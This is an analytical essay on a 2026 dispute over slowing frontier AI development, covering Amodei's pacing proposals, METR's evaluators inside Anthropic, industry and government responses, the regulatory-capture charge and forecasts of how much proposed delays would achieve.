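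In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers that METR doesn't deserve that trust as an independent check. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with ties that close. Gyges also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

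The last objection is the hardest to answer. Amodei cites banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees, but a bank can't remove its supervisor. Friendship with the staff may bias an evaluator, though it may also help the evaluator find out what is going on. Expertise can't make up for lacking the power to stay. A law could give evaluators that power, and by November Amodei was asking for such a law.

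OpenAI is the only other company known to have promised similar access. Altman made the promise on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Six AI companies made a weaker promise on 29 September, when they and Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which could mean anything from six people with staff passes to an annual visit.

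### Who supported a slowdown

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's essay. The three men are rivals: Amodei left OpenAI to found its main competitor, and Musk had spent much of the spring in court trying to have Altman removed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also gave the essay at least qualified support.

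The structure of the problem makes this agreement less surprising. Axios compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory. Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or slow down, and score the results like this:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You slow** | 3 | 1 |
| **You race** | 4 | 2 |

Each side scores one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. So both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they slowed down together. A chief executive with these preferences can sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to slow down first. Personal dislike doesn't change the scores, but it makes an unenforced promise harder to believe, so rivals who distrust each other have more reason to want evaluators and a law.

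Someone who doesn't think racing is dangerous, or who profits from it, would score "both race" above "both slow" in the same table. They would see no dilemma and could be expected to object to slowing down. Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both opposed a slowdown. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the racers and would lose sales under tighter export controls.

Commercial interest doesn't explain everyone's position, though. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July letter. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, had reservations about a plan that Nadella partly supported. People with the same employer and similar financial stakes disagreed, so their beliefs about the danger or about what would work must have mattered too.

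Some opponents of slowing down still accepted audits. At the White House in September, Zuckerberg said the companies had agreed to several layers of audits and controls, and stressed that the public needed confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A company that expects to pass an audit can agree to one without agreeing that AI is moving too fast. Amodei presents evaluators as the first step towards pacing, but Zuckerberg could accept them without supporting any further steps.

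Trump was hostile to slowing AI down, yet signed the accord on audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". China's foreign ministry was hostile too. A plan that offers China talks while withholding chips gives Beijing little reason to welcome it, but during a state visit that September the two governments agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

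The Turing laureates played only a small part in the dispute. Hinton and LeCun kept arguing over whether AI might kill everyone, but the executives controlled the training schedules, and they mostly argued about who would have to stop and who would check that they had.

### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an investor who has served as Trump's AI adviser, is among those who accuse Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture. Amodei anticipates the accusation in his September essay and replies that commercial pressure makes the danger worse, and that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. He has a stake in how Anthropic's motives are judged, so comparing what each explanation predicts is more useful than relying on his account.

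The timing of Amodei's change of position does little to show whether he was sincere or wanted to weaken Anthropic's competitors. He rejected a pause in 2023, when OpenAI led the field, and called for pacing in 2026, when Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that wanted to weaken its competitors would choose such a moment, and Karpf stresses this, noting that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion market. But the models also became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, so someone who sincerely held Amodei's stated views would have changed his mind at about the same time.

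Such a company would also want rules with high fixed costs. If a team of evaluators cost $10 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of it on the team, while one with $500 million would spend 2%. Compulsory evaluators would therefore burden a newcomer more, unless the law exempted small companies or the government paid. Amodei's proposed waiting period, by contrast, would hurt the company with the strongest model most, because it would have to leave that model idle.

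The strongest sign that Amodei is not seeking protection is in the details of his proposals. Large companies that want protection usually seek a single federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and immunity from lawsuits for anyone who complies. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei rejecting both. He wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and he wants careless companies to remain liable even if they have obeyed the rules.

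Altman and Musk's support for the plan also counts against the idea that it serves only Anthropic, since a slowdown that froze the companies' current ranking would leave theirs behind. Their support doesn't rule out a scheme that benefits all the large companies, which could agree to spend less on research, keep selling their existing products and use the government to hold off new competitors.

A rival proposal shows how profitable slowing down could be for AI companies. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. In its illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, so the companies would sell more and do less research. Amodei prefers to block particular models that lack adequate safeguards, so he isn't pushing the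 most obviously profitable version.

On the public evidence, the narrow charge looks weak and the broader one is unproven. Anthropic's private lobbying would be a better test. The charge would be largely right if the company's lobbyists were asking Congress for immunity or a ban on state laws while its chief executive opposed both in public.

Karpf is willing to take Amodei's concern seriously, but he thinks the head of the leading company shouldn't be the one to decide how fast the industry goes, whatever his motives. Amodei's plan is partly consistent with this view, because it ends in laws and treaties. Until those exist, however, Anthropic chooses its evaluators, what to redact and its own pace.

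### A delay of six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment before it began, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

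The law he outlined that day would require assessments, audits and inside evaluators, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. It would also make a company wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try this voluntarily for 14 days.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate what these measures would achieve. The estimated effect of the six-week delay is to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about ten hours per week of delay. Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run can use better methods when it starts.

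A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new AI model, so the delays add up. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate how much this would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; 37 days to superintelligence |
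| 60–90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 126 days to superintelligence, for a 60-day wait |
| Cap of 15% on computing for capability research | About a year |

Even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is nearly as good. If this estimate is right, Amodei's own measures would fall well short of the one- or two-year delay he had hoped for.

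There is considerable doubt about these figures. They all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they can't confirm one another, and Lifland gives wide uncertainty ranges for them. The group also has a position in the dispute, since it wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. But a forecaster who wanted to exaggerate the value of slowing down would be unlikely to produce an estimate as low as two days. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the numbers, because it makes sense that delaying one run matters less than restricting all research.

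The estimate also measures how much the delay changes when dangerous AI arrives, but Amodei didn't give that as the reason for the delay. Even though it hardly changes the timing, the delay could be worthwhile if Anthropic spends the six weeks making its model harder to steal. A better test is whether the company's security and alignment have noticeably improved by January, which METR's staff may be able to judge.

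Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was less patient. He had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, when the sensible thing was to stop. After reading the new essay, he changed the 50 to 85. Amodei would reply that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can make it safe.

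The disagreement is partly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks getting them that low will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so no purely American slowdown could be enough. People who agree AI is dangerous can therefore disagree about whether six weeks is a substantial sacrifice or merely symbolic.

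Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The rise fits the suspicion that caution is good for business, but investors may simply have feared something worse, and one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### How far each measure has got

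As of early December 2026, the measures in the dispute stand as follows.

| Measure | Furthest stage | Position |
|---|---|---|
| International effort to develop tools for pacing | Discussed | Altman says he has raised the need for pacing with White House officials |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Carried out | METR has had access since October; no law requires it |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Promised | Altman's commitment of 12 September |
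| Outside auditors or evaluators at the accord's other signatories | Promised | Voluntary; the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding |
| Agreed speed limits among companies | Endorsed | Some company heads are in favour, but competition law is an obstacle |
| Six-week training delay at Anthropic | Being carried out | Due to last until at least January |
| 14-day waiting period at Anthropic | Promised | An experiment |
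| 60–90-day waiting period in law | Proposed only | Amodei's suggestion of 30 November |
| Cap on computing for capability research | Proposed only | Larsen and Dean's suggestion of 18 November |
| Coordination with China | Promised, in one small part | A hotline for reporting incidents |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Discussed | Sanders's bill |

Companies have carried out only the measures they could take alone. None of the listed measures is binding, and companies can reverse any they have taken. The measures that would slow everyone's AI development, which almost all the supporters say they want, have made the least progress.

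### Incidents or arguments?

Nobody in the dispute had asked for the strongest restrictions of 2026, so they aren't on this list. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. By late July, according to Nolan, export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These restrictions had legal force, and the companies complied. The employees' letter and Amodei's September essay came later, so they can't have caused the restrictions. The models' capabilities seem to have been enough to prompt them.

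The role of the attack on Hugging Face is less clear. The attack can't explain Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism on 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed it. Nor can it explain Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay about how slowly politics moves compared with AI, which had appeared by 10 June. Anthropic was responding first to the speed of its own research.

The breach probably had more effect on OpenAI. Altman had been a leading advocate of going faster, and his personal argument with Amodei had not changed that in five years of competition. He cited the attack as the reason for pausing OpenAI's training, and later spoke of slowing down to give society time to "harden" itself against new capabilities.

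Anthropic's June warning may have shaped the letter's content, while the breach probably made people more willing to sign it. The letter is about automated research, the subject of the warning, and doesn't mention escaping models. The organisers probably began before 21 July, since seven days is a short time to agree on wording with a rival company and collect more than a thousand names. Mowshowitz, who isn't an employee, had considered a deliberate slowdown premature, but the attack made him less sure.

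The breach may have had more influence on the commitment to evaluators. METR published its investigation of the breach on 26 August, and Amodei cited it 17 days later when he proposed giving such groups permanent access. The investigation had just shown that outsiders could learn something useful inside a company. But companies and campaigners had been discussing outside evaluation for years, and SB 1047 would have required audits, so the breach can at most have determined when the idea was adopted.

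Critics had less visible effect on the plan. Gyges attacked METR's independence in mid-September, and a month later Anthropic published its criteria for independent evaluators and named two more evaluators. The criticism could have prompted these steps, but the White House accord, which came in between, also called for independent evaluators, and Anthropic didn't mention the criticism. Karpf's objection to self-regulation can't have prompted Amodei's request for laws, because that request was already in the essay Karpf was criticising.

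Dated drafts of the letter could settle much of this. A draft from early July would show that the breach didn't inspire the letter, and OpenAI's suggested changes would show whether the company strengthened or weakened the request before endorsing it.
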